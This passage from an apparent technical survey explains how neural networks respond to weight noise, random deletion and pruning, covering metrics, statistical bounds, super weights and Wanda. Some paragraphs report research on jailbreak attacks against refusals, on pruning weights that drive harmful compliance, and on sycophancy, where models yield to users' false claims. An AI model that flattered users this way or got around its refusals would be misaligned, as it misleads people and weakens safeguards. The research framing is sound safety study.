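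The objection matters less for damage tests if the noise is physical. On a chip that adds noise of the same size to every stored weight, the unit with weights of 10 and 0.1 would fail more often, and an engineer could fix it by rescaling the weights back to 1 and 1. The objection matters much more if someone uses a fixed σ to argue that one training method produces more robust functions than another, because the difference might lie only in how the weights are scaled. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that the changes a network measurement ignores are part of its meaning.

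### What to measure after the damage

Loss and accuracy compare the damaged network's outputs with the correct answers, while KL divergence and top-1 disagreement compare them with the undamaged network's outputs. The KL divergence is Σpᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the undamaged and damaged networks, respectively, give to answer i. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Top-1 disagreement is the share of predictions for which the two networks' most likely answers differ.

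These measures can give very different results. The table shows two invented cases of damage for one question with three possible answers, where A is correct.

| | A | B | C | Loss | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | A |
| First case | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.42 | A |
| Second case | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.01 | B |

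In the first case, the network has changed a lot, but neither the loss nor the top answer shows it. In the second, a tiny change made the answer wrong.

Comparing a network with its undamaged version also simplifies the mathematics. As in Lu and Ni's tests, the slope term in the second-order approximation vanishes, even if training stopped early. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) get the same simplification by using half the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. However, such a measure counts every change as damage, even one that corrects a mistake.

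Loss also depends on confidence. Multiplying a classifier's final outputs by a positive constant doesn't change its top answers, but it does change the loss and how the loss responds to noise. Even adaptive sharpness has this weakness, so Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their measurements after dividing each set of outputs by its standard deviation.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Suppose a network answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After damage, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong, corrects 8 earlier mistakes and replaces 5 wrong answers with different wrong answers. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but top-1 disagreement is 23%.

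Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, measured this kind of disagreement in two types of language model, BERT and the older BiLSTM. They trained 30 copies of each pruned and unpruned model from different starting points and took a majority vote among each set of copies. A test example on which the two votes differ is a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE. One of the tasks, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they pruned BERT by magnitude in several rounds with fine-tuning, these were the shares of PIEs, next to those for random pruning on the same schedule:

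| Weights removed | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| Random | 4% | 11% | 17% | 66% |

The 66% is roughly what you would expect if the pruned model gave the same answer to every question, since SNLI has three classes of similar size. Most pruning methods could remove up to half the weights with a tolerable loss of average accuracy, but accuracy on the PIEs fell much further.

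That last result follows partly from the definition of a PIE. The two majority votes agree on every other example, so any difference in their accuracy has to come from the PIEs. The definition doesn't determine which examples are PIEs, but Tropeano and colleagues found that they tend to be longer and harder to read, and that in the training data they are concentrated among the examples with the most influence on learning. These models had further training during or after pruning, or started training already pruned, so the percentages don't measure the immediate effect of deleting weights.

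For a model that writes text, the strictest measure is whether the damaged model produces exactly the same text. A single changed token fails this test and can alter everything after it. If damage changed each token with an independent probability of 1%, only about 13% of 200-token answers would stay the same. Chen and colleagues observed that noise often restructured a model's sentences while its final answer stayed correct, even though the model always chose the most likely next token. An exact-match test would count those outputs as damaged even though a benchmark would still mark them correct. They also saw flat basins mainly with benchmarks that mark generated answers right or wrong, whereas scores on likelihood-based benchmarks changed smoothly.

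Automatic scores can also be misleading when a model is badly damaged. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted weights to stop models from complying with harmful requests. One existing measure counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counted the pruned models' garbled and off-topic replies as successes. Orgad and colleagues therefore switched to a score that also requires the reply to contain specific, relevant information.

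Guessing also sets a floor on scores. A ruined model still scores about 25% on MMLU, a test with four options per question. Chen and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that the worst and best scores on its curve became 0 and 1. This makes the shapes of the curves easier to compare but hides how many points each drop represents.

### Turning a curve into one number

A degradation curve has to become a single number before anyone can rank networks by it, and the ranking can depend on which number. Here are two invented networks under random zeroing:

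| Fraction zeroed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network A | 90% | 88% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy of network B | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% | 60% |

A is more robust by initial slope, because it loses 2 points of accuracy over the first step while B loses 8. Lowering A's accuracy by 5 points also takes a greater strength, about 0.14 against 0.06 for B if we draw straight lines between the measurements. B is more robust by area under the curve, with an average accuracy over the range of about 76% against 68% for A. Halving B's accuracy also takes a greater strength, at least 0.4 against about 0.32 for A.

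The initial slope is the easiest measure to connect with theory. For random zeroing, it is the sum of the effects of deleting each weight on its own. For Gaussian noise, the initial slope against σ is zero for every network, so it is more useful to take the slope against σ², which is ½tr(H). The initial slope works better for loss than for accuracy, because small changes in accuracy are hard to tell from chance. Area under the curve uses all the measurements, but it depends on where the range ends. If the test above had stopped at 0.2, A would have scored better on area too.

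The strength that causes a set loss of performance is the easiest measure to interpret, but it requires choosing a tolerance. Matveev and colleagues applied this kind of measure to pruning without retraining by counting the parameters a network must keep for its performance to stay within a tolerance. They compared this with the number of Hessian directions, each a combination of many weights, needed to reconstruct the trained network equally well. In one experiment, small "student" networks learned to copy a fixed "teacher". Once the student was wider than the teacher, each extra unit added only 1.7 necessary directions, down from 10.8, while the number of weights that pruning had to keep continued to grow. The slowdown appeared at moderate tolerances but not at very tight ones. The scaling problem also affects a count of directions, since rescaling ReLU units changes which directions have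 the most curvature.

All these summaries describe average damage. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a worst-case indicator, the largest rise in loss that any weight change of a given size can cause. Random draws would almost never find this worst case in a large network. The damage from a small change depends on how closely the change lines up with the gradient, and in a network with 20 million weights, a random direction typically produces about one five-thousandth of the greatest possible effect. Sun and colleagues therefore construct the change from the gradient.

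The test used ResNet-34, an image classifier with 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In the random version, every weight moved by the same amount, up or down at random. In the gradient-based version, the step size was the same, but each weight moved in the direction that should raise the loss most.

| Change to each weight | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, gradient-based directions |
|---|---|---|
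| 0.0001 | about 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | about 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |

In a network that parses sentences, gradient-based changes of 0.01 to only 100 weights cut the score from 87.3 to 64.6, while random changes of the same size had no visible effect. The gradient-based method needs a nonzero gradient, and its estimate becomes less accurate as the changes grow. Near a minimum, where the gradient almost vanishes, the worst direction for a small change is the one with the greatest curvature. The worst case matters for deliberate attacks and for training that happens to push the weights in a harmful direction, but the average is more relevant for random hardware noise.

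### Repeats and confidence

A precise average requires many random draws. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of four draws has a standard error of 3 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 36 draws. Even a hundred draws on one trained network can't show whether another network, trained the same way from different initial weights, would respond similarly, so supporting a claim about a training method requires testing several trained networks.

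Some tests check whether enough directions are safe, rather than measuring the average damage. Suppose a test adds noise in 44 independent random directions and the network passes every time. If 90% or fewer of all directions were safe, the chance of 44 passes in a row would be at most 0.9⁴⁴, which is just under 0.01. So we can say with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions are safe. At least 44 passes are needed for this, because 0.9⁴³ is just over 0.01.

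This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers samples that include failures. With one failure, the same claim needs 64 draws. A claim that over 99% of directions are safe needs 459 draws without a failure. The number of weights doesn't enter the calculation, so a few dozen draws can support a claim about a space with billions of dimensions.

Chen and colleagues applied this bound to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They concluded with 99% confidence that, at σ = 0.01, over 90% of directions left its score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, unchanged. This result covers only one model, one benchmark and one noise level, and just under 10% of directions could still damage the model. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, even a short step along it destroyed the abilities they tested.

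### Controls for targeted deletion

When researchers delete weights that they believe support a particular behaviour, they need to show that deleting other weights would not have had the same effect. Deleting randomly chosen weights is a weak control. Researchers usually choose the targeted weights by scoring each one by weight times gradient, so the targeted weights tend to be large and may be concentrated in certain layers. Random weights would on average be smaller and more spread out, so deleting them might do less damage even if the targeted weights had no special role in the behaviour.

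Magnitude-matched random pruning controls for both differences. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad selected 1,000 weights that seemed to make a model give in to users' false claims. For the control, they divided the weights in each matrix into ten equal-sized groups by absolute value, counted the selected weights in each group, and randomly drew the same number of other weights from that group. The table shows how often each model gave in to a user's challenge on questions it had first answered correctly.

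| Model | Original | Targeted deletion | Matched random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |

They also recorded the change in the answer's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can shift even when the model's answer stays the same.

Orgad and colleagues used the same kind of control for harmful responses. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights sharply reduced harmful output under attacks designed to get around the model's refusals. Deleting random weights matched in number, location and approximate size changed neither harmful output nor general performance in any of three draws, so the effect depended on which weights were deleted.

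The matching is imperfect because the group with the largest weights has no upper limit, so targeted weights in it could still be larger than their random counterparts. Two weights of equal size can also have very different curvatures. A random control therefore can't distinguish weights that serve one behaviour from weights that are important to the whole model. Distinguishing them requires tests of other abilities, and in both studies the targeted deletions left most of those abilities largely intact.

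Orgad and colleagues added a more demanding control, sparing the top-scoring weights and deleting the next-ranked ones. This reduced harmful responses less than deleting the top-scoring weights did, and the difference was larger in the two Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked weights also impaired instruction following more.

These random controls reveal little about a network's general tolerance of random zeroing, because they delete only 1,000 of its billions of weights. Matching weights by size also doesn't help to compare random zeroing with magnitude pruning, because the two methods differ in the sizes of the weights they remove. That comparison should match the relative perturbation size, which is the length of the vector of weight changes divided by the length of the weight vector.

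## Random zeroing

A network keeps working after random zeroing only if each unit's weighted input sum still resembles the original when many of its terms are removed. The sum shrinks predictably if it consists of many small terms with the same sign, but its size and sign can change unpredictably if it is the small difference between large positive and negative terms.

### One unit

Before the bias, a unit's total is z = Σwᵢxᵢ. Zeroing each weight with probability p keeps each contribution wᵢxᵢ with probability 1 − p, so over many draws the new total has

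mean (1 − p)z and variance p(1 − p) Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

The mean depends on the sum of the contributions but the variance depends on the sum of their squares, so two units with the same total can react very differently. Let z = 10 and p = 0.5. One unit receives 1,000 contributions of 0.01, and the other receives 505 contributions of +1 and 495 of −1. Both means fall to 5. The first unit's total has a standard deviation of 0.16, so it will almost certainly be between 4.5 and 5.5. The second unit's total has a standard deviation of 15.8, so it is zero or negative in more than a third of draws, and a ReLU unit then outputs zero.

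Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

√(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σwᵢ²xᵢ²) / |z|

For n equal contributions, the last part is 1/√n, so the total is more robust when n is larger. If a single contribution dominates, the last part is close to 1 however many other weights the unit has, and the unit fails whenever the dominant weight is deleted. The contributions also depend on the input, so a unit's robustness can vary between examples.

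### Rescaling the survivors

Dividing every surviving weight by 1 − p restores the mean to z but raises the variance to [p/(1 − p)] Σwᵢ²xᵢ². The table shows both units before and after this correction. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the original total of 10.

| | 1,000 contributions of 0.01 | 505 of +1 and 495 of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean after zeroing | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 15.8 |
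| Typical error | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| Mean after rescaling | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 31.6 |
| Typical error | 0.32 | 31.6 |

Rescaling nearly eliminates the error in the redundant unit and nearly doubles it in the cancelling one. In any single draw, rescaling multiplies the total by one number, so it cannot restore lost information. In a plain ReLU network without biases, it wouldn't change the top answer, because every output would grow by the same factor. Rescaling helps when the network has another component with a fixed scale, such as a bias, a smooth activation function or a connection that skips a layer.

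The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed how random deletion in wide, fully connected, untrained ReLU networks affects the last layer's response to a small change in the input. Deleting a fraction p of the connections in a network with L layers multiplies this response by about (1 − p)^(L/2), so deleting half the connections in a ten-layer network makes it about 32 times weaker.

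Dividing the surviving weights by √(1 − p) corrects this. Untrained weights are random with mean zero, so their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of a total depends on the sum of the squared contributions. Deletion reduces that sum by the fraction p. Dividing by 1 − p instead would make the response 32 times too strong in the ten-layer example. Trained networks presumably contain both redundant and cancelling sums, so it isn't clear from theory alone which factor suits them best.

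Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested the correction on trained recurrent networks. These networks feed their units' activations back into themselves at every time step, which makes them especially sensitive to a change in the overall strength of their connections. Senthil and Chaudhuri trained three networks on each of eight neuroscience tasks involving abilities such as working memory and timing, then deleted 10% to 80% of the recurrent connections without retraining. The table shows accuracy relative to the intact network, averaged over that range.

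| Method | Average share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.09 |
| Random deletion, survivors divided by 1 − p | 0.65 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.69 |
| Magnitude pruning, survivors divided by the fraction kept | 0.08 |
| Noise-prune | 0.86 |

Plain random deletion left the networks performing close to chance even when it removed few connections. Rescaling made random deletion work almost as well as magnitude pruning, so much of the harm in these networks came from the loss of overall strength. The same rescaling ruined the performance of magnitude-pruned networks. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, so the network loses much less strength than the number of deleted connections suggests, and rescaling overcorrects.

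Noise-prune, the method Senthil and Chaudhuri studied, gives each connection its own probability of survival, which is higher for strong connections and lower for those that seem to duplicate other routes through the network. Each surviving weight is then divided by its probability, so a connection with a 1% chance of surviving becomes 100 times stronger if it does. When the method removed 70% of the connections, the median factor was 2.3, but the largest factor in each network averaged 872. Limiting all factors to 3.7 raised the average share of accuracy kept by 0.027. This is consistent with the variance that large factors add, because a rare survivor with a huge weight preserves the average over many draws but distorts the one network that has it. It also matters which connection gets which probability, since the share fell to 0.34, well below the result for equal probabilities, when Senthil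 and Chaudhuri shuffled the probabilities at random.

### Deleting the changes from fine-tuning

Random deletion is far less harmful when a deleted weight is reset to a sensible value instead of zero. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied random deletion to the differences between the weights of a fine-tuned language model and those of its pretrained base model. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets a random share p of these differences to zero, divides the rest by 1 − p, and adds the result to the pretrained weights.

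Models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and following instructions could lose 90% of the differences with little effect on their scores. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, still did well after losing 99%, although the versions with 7 and 13 billion did not. Rescaling was essential at high deletion rates. Yu and colleagues compared WizardMath-7B's activations before and after deletion using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. With 90% of the differences deleted, the similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

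The variance formula explains why the rate can be so high. With rescaling, random deletion adds an error to each weight with a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times the size of the value subject to deletion. This factor is 3 at p = 0.9 and 1/3 at p = 0.1. Dropping 90% of the fine-tuning changes therefore disturbs a network less than dropping 10% of its full weights if the changes are less than a ninth as large as the weights.

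The changes were small, usually below 0.002, and DARE failed when they were larger. WizardCoder-Python-13B is based on Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with long further training on code. When Yu and colleagues measured its changes from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, many were above 0.01. Dropping 10% of these changes cut its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero. DARE's success therefore shows that small changes are redundant, but it provides little evidence about whether the full weights are.

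### AlexNet, one layer at a time

Cheney and colleagues carried out the fullest early study of random zeroing in a modern image classifier, using a trained copy of AlexNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Preliminary tests showed that layers differed greatly in sensitivity, so the researchers damaged one layer at a time and averaged three to five runs. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. The intact network scored 0.791, and random guessing would score 0.005.

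| Layer losing half its connections | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.791 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.269 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.607 |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer | 0.708 or above |

Deleting 30% of the connections into the first layer reduced accuracy more than deleting 70% of those into any of the top three convolutional layers. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the first layer lost connections, whereas in the later convolutional layers it changed little at first and then dropped steeply. Cheney and colleagues interpreted the initial stability as a sign that units in the later layers receive overlapping information, so one connection can substitute for another.

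They suggested that the first layer lacks this redundancy because it receives only pixels. Many first-layer units in image classifiers detect edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other. Deleting half the weights at random upsets that balance, which may also contribute to the layer's sensitivity. Errors that start in the first layer also pass through more of the network, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity hardly changed from the third convolutional layer to the fifth.

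Removing whole units was the more harmful kind of deletion, and it produced different accuracy curves. Accuracy fell almost linearly when units were removed from the second to fifth convolutional layers, as if each unit supplied separate information. In the first layer, removing 30% of the units eliminated over 70% of the network's accuracy, and removing 50% eliminated over 95%. Most of the damage came from the first few removals, so these units seem to work as a set. In the output layer, accuracy fell exactly linearly, as it must, because each unit stands for one label.

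For Gaussian noise, Cheney and colleagues measured σ in units of each layer's own standard deviation. Early layers were again the most fragile. At one standard deviation, noise in any single layer after the second convolutional one reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The deeper classifier VGG-16 behaved similarly. Noise in any one of its later layers reduced accuracy by at most about 5% at one standard deviation and 24% at two. But noise in its second layer reduced accuracy by only 3.6% and 15.3% at those levels, so being close to the input doesn't by itself make a layer fragile.

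Deleting up to 80% of the connections into either of AlexNet's first two dense layers reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Both layers were trained with dropout, which zeroes randomly chosen units at every training step, so the network had learned to work with parts of them missing. The number of connections may also help explain the tolerance, since each unit in the first dense layer has 9,216 incoming weights, against 363 in the first convolutional layer. Nobody retrained AlexNet without dropout to separate the two explanations.

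### A bound for whole networks

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) tested dropout in a more controlled way in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. They trained small digit-recognition networks at different dropout rates, the highest slightly above the 5% rate at which units would later fail. Training with dropout at about that failure rate made the networks more robust. The paper's main aim was a theoretical guarantee, which extends the analysis of one unit to a whole network.

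In their model, each unit in a layer crashes independently with probability p and then outputs zero. Let aᵢ be the first-order estimate of how much the network's output changes if unit i crashes: minus the unit's activation, times the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Then the output error Δ has

mean ≈ pΣaᵢ and variance ≈ pΣaᵢ²

This is the formula for a single unit again, with 1 − p close enough to 1 to leave out. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number can stray far from its mean, turns it into a guarantee. The same steps apply to the loss:

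P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ Var(Δ)/(ε − E[Δ])², for any ε above the mean error

For example, suppose the output is the average of 1,000 units that all have the value 1, and each unit crashes with probability 0.001. The mean error is −0.001 and the variance is about one in a million, so the chance that the error differs from its mean by more than 0.01 is at most 1%. If the output instead copied a single unit, it would drop from 1 to 0 with probability 0.001, and the other 999 units would do nothing to reduce that error.

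The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Crashes are rare, with p no more than about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.
- Every layer has at least about 100 units.
- As layers get wider, neighbouring units compute similar functions, and the output responds smoothly to changes in them.

The third assumption matters most because it makes each unit's influence shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the layer's width. The variance therefore also falls in proportion to 1/n, but the mean error doesn't shrink with width. Nothing in ordinary training arranges units this way, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues added training penalties that favour similar neighbouring units. They also caution that the underlying approximation fails for ReLU because its kink violates the smoothness condition.

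Under these conditions, a layer with few units can become a single point of failure. AlexNet fits this prediction. Its fragile first layer has 96 units, while the later convolutional layers have 256 or 384 and the tolerant dense layers have 4,096. The match is only suggestive, though, because AlexNet uses ReLU and deleting half of a layer exceeds the failure rates covered by the bound by a factor of hundreds.

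### Random deletion in language models

Large language models can collapse after losing a small share of their full weights at random. As a comparison for DARE, Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of the full weights of several fine-tuned models. WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 64.2% to 0.4%, and WizardLM-13B's score for following instructions fell from 67.2% to 8.6%. Models with 7, 34 and 70 billion weights collapsed similarly. Two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, also got worse but were less sensitive.

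Part of that difference could come from the tests. BERT and RoBERTa only had to judge sentences, whereas one wrong word can spoil a written solution to a mathematics problem.

The collapse at 10% is good evidence that full weights are less expendable than fine-tuning changes, but weak evidence that large models in general break at that point. Yu and colleagues saw the same collapse with magnitude pruning, whereas earlier work summarised in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) found that magnitude pruning could remove 30% to 50% of the weights of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, without retraining. Something in the DARE set-up may have made deletion unusually harmful.

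### Super weights

Deleting one of a few critical weights can ruin a language model that has billions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such "super weight" in Llama-7B. Setting it to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model produced gibberish. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead raised perplexity only to 6.08.

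The super weight stands out because it is large and multiplies a very large input, though it isn't the largest weight in the model. The product is an enormous activation in an early layer. Connections that skip layers then carry this activation through the rest of the network at the same size, whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shrinks the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the effect.

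Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. Given a prompt that stated summer is hot and then began a sentence about winter, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six. Yu and colleagues found these weights by running a single prompt and looking for spikes in the activations entering and leaving each layer. Subramanian and colleagues checked whether the choice of prompt mattered by running 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time. They also zeroed the known super weights of five models. ARC-Easy, in the last column, is a set of science questions with four options each.

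| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy although its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Ranking four fixed answers is much easier than predicting ordinary text, so accuracy alone would have made the damage look moderate.

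In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two weights with the largest absolute values in the relevant layers, with no measurable effect. They concluded that not all language models have super weights. But they didn't search these five models for activation spikes, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a weight's size alone doesn't identify it as a super weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern on a larger scale, where a very small number of a model's subnetworks are pivotal.

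Super weights violate the fault-tolerance bound's assumption that every part's influence shrinks as the network grows. They also make averages misleading. If a test zeroes each weight of Llama-7B with probability 0.01, the super weight survives in 99 draws out of 100. If we ignore all other damage, perplexity stays at 5.67 in those draws and reaches 1,211 in the remaining one. The expected perplexity is about 18, which no draw would produce.

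A researcher who ran ten draws would have a 90% chance of never deleting the super weight. A run of 44 draws would be harmless about 64% of the time, and that many harmless draws would be enough to show with 99% confidence that over 90% of draws are safe. Deleting fewer weights makes a hit even less likely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* used a control that deleted 1,000 random weights from a model with eight billion, which would almost never hit one particular weight. Raising p makes a hit more likely, but the other deletions then do so much damage that they can hide its effect.

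Super weights probably don't explain why the models in the DARE comparison collapsed when 10% of their weights were deleted. Yu and colleagues found a single super weight in Llama-2-13B, the model from which WizardMath-13B derives. They also found that instruction fine-tuning left a model's super weights in the same positions. A random 10% deletion has only a 10% chance of removing that one weight, so if the model collapsed in every draw, the cause would have to be the combined loss of many ordinary weights.

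## Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, so it avoids the chance removal of large weights that makes random deletion so variable. It works well when all the weights in a layer receive inputs of similar size. In language models, input sizes often differ within a layer, and the methods that replaced magnitude pruning there use both the weights and their inputs to choose which weights to remove.

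### The algorithm

Without retraining, magnitude pruning has four steps:

1. Score every weight by its absolute value, |w|.
2. Choose a sparsity p, and find the threshold that a fraction p of the scores fall below.
3. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
4. Test the network.

Researchers sometimes prune only some layers. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) prune only the linear layers, which hold about 99% of the weights. They don't prune the first layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, or the last, which converts such lists into predictions.

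The threshold can apply to each layer separately or to the whole network. Suppose two equal-sized layers have normally distributed weights centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2. To remove half the weights, per-layer thresholds remove 50% from each layer. A single global threshold would be about 0.031, and would remove 88% of the first layer's weights and 12% of the second's. If the network depends on the first layer, the global threshold can ruin it while leaving most of the second layer untouched. Per-layer thresholds prevent this, but they remove the same share of weights from every layer, even if some layers tolerate pruning less well than others.

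LAMP is a compromise between the two. *Stochastic Pruning for Neural Networks* (Avendaño Muñoz, Cohen and Omidvar, 2025) describes it as scoring each weight relative to the others in its layer, then ranking these scores across the whole network. Two weights of the same size can therefore have different scores if they are in different layers.

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights at once, and gradual pruning removes them in stages. For plain magnitude pruning without retraining, both produce the same network if the thresholds cover the same groups of weights, because the surviving weights and their ranking never change. Gradual pruning helps only if something changes between stages, for example because the scores depend on the partly pruned network, as in the experiments by Laurent and colleagues, or because the surviving weights are trained.

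*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot and gradual pruning on LLaMA-2-7B, using a score that multiplies each weight by its average absolute gradient. Both methods used the same amount of training, restricted to a small share of the weights. At 50% sparsity, one-shot pruning gave a perplexity of 6.54 and gradual pruning 6.66. At 90%, the figures were 34.17 and 20.98. Most of the benefit came from the first few stages, since four stages already reached 22.04. Without any training, gradual pruning to 90% gave a perplexity of 463, so removing weights gradually offers little protection by itself.

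### Why small weights are often safe to remove

The table shows how little magnitude pruning changes the weight vector if the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Share of weights removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative perturbation size | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Share of the squared length removed | 1.5% | 7% | 22% | 56% |

The bottom row grows roughly with the cube of the fraction removed, p, when p is small. The normal distribution is almost flat near zero, so the threshold rises in proportion to p. The removed weights then have an average square proportional to p², and there are p times n of them. If the loss had the same curvature in every direction and no slope, doubling the fraction removed would multiply the loss increase by about eight, compared with about two under random zeroing. The second-order approximation therefore predicts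 a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise for magnitude pruning, even if nothing special happens at any particular sparsity.

Small weights may also be left over from the network's random initial values. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2025) treats each trained weight matrix as a signal learned from the data plus random noise. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes the singular values, or strengths in different directions, of a purely random matrix. Comparing it with the singular values of a trained matrix gives an estimate of how much of that matrix is noise. On this view, the small entries that pruning sets to zero are probably noise.

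Using this approach, they removed 30% to 50% of the parameters of vision transformers with less than 1% loss of accuracy. They also used penalties on the weights and fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Under the simplest version of the theory, small singular values should also be noise, but removing them made the networks significantly worse, and they dropped that step.

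### When the input is large

A weight affects a unit only through its product with an input. Suppose a unit has one weight of 0.05, whose input has a norm of 100 over a set of test tokens, and another of 1, whose input has a norm of 1. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. The first weight contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the size of the unit's output, and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, which causes five times as much error as removing the second would.

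Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in language models with more than about six billion weights, a few activation features are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Deleting these features badly damages the model's predictions.

Sun and colleagues proposed a method called Wanda, for "weights and activations", which scores each weight by

|w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the weight's input over the test tokens. In the example, the scores are 5 and 1, so Wanda removes the second weight. The score is exactly the size of the change in the unit's output if that weight alone goes. To measure the norms, Wanda needs only a small sample of text, usually 128 passages, and one run of the model. It prunes each layer before measuring the inputs to the next, so later scores reflect the damage already done. The surviving weights keep their values.

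Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. When the loss is the squared error in one unit's output, the curvature for a weight is proportional to ‖x‖², so Optimal Brain Damage would score the weight by w²‖x‖². This is the square of Wanda's score and gives the same ranking. However, Wanda is designed to preserve the output of each unit separately, rather than the loss of the whole network as in Optimal Brain Damage.

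Wanda also ranks the incoming weights of each unit separately, instead of ranking a whole layer together, and removes the same share from every unit. Sun and colleagues tested several ways of grouping the weights at 50% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning.

| Weights compete within | Magnitude | Wanda's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| The weights leading into one unit | 13.41 | 7.26 |
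| The weights that receive the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The bottom row is good evidence that input size is the main problem. When all the competing weights receive the same input, that input cannot affect their ranking, so magnitude and Wanda select the same weights. This grouping alone lowered magnitude pruning's result from 17.29 to 8.86, without measuring activations.

The best way to group weights for ranking depends on the kind of network. In two image classifiers, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT-B, ranking all the weights in a layer together worked slightly better than ranking them within each unit. Wanda's score still did better than magnitude in these classifiers, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity.

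### Adjusting the surviving weights

Wanda ignores interactions between weights. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, introduced a few months earlier, uses them to repair some of the damage. It adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time, and looks for sparse weights Ŵ that keep the layer's outputs close to the originals by minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

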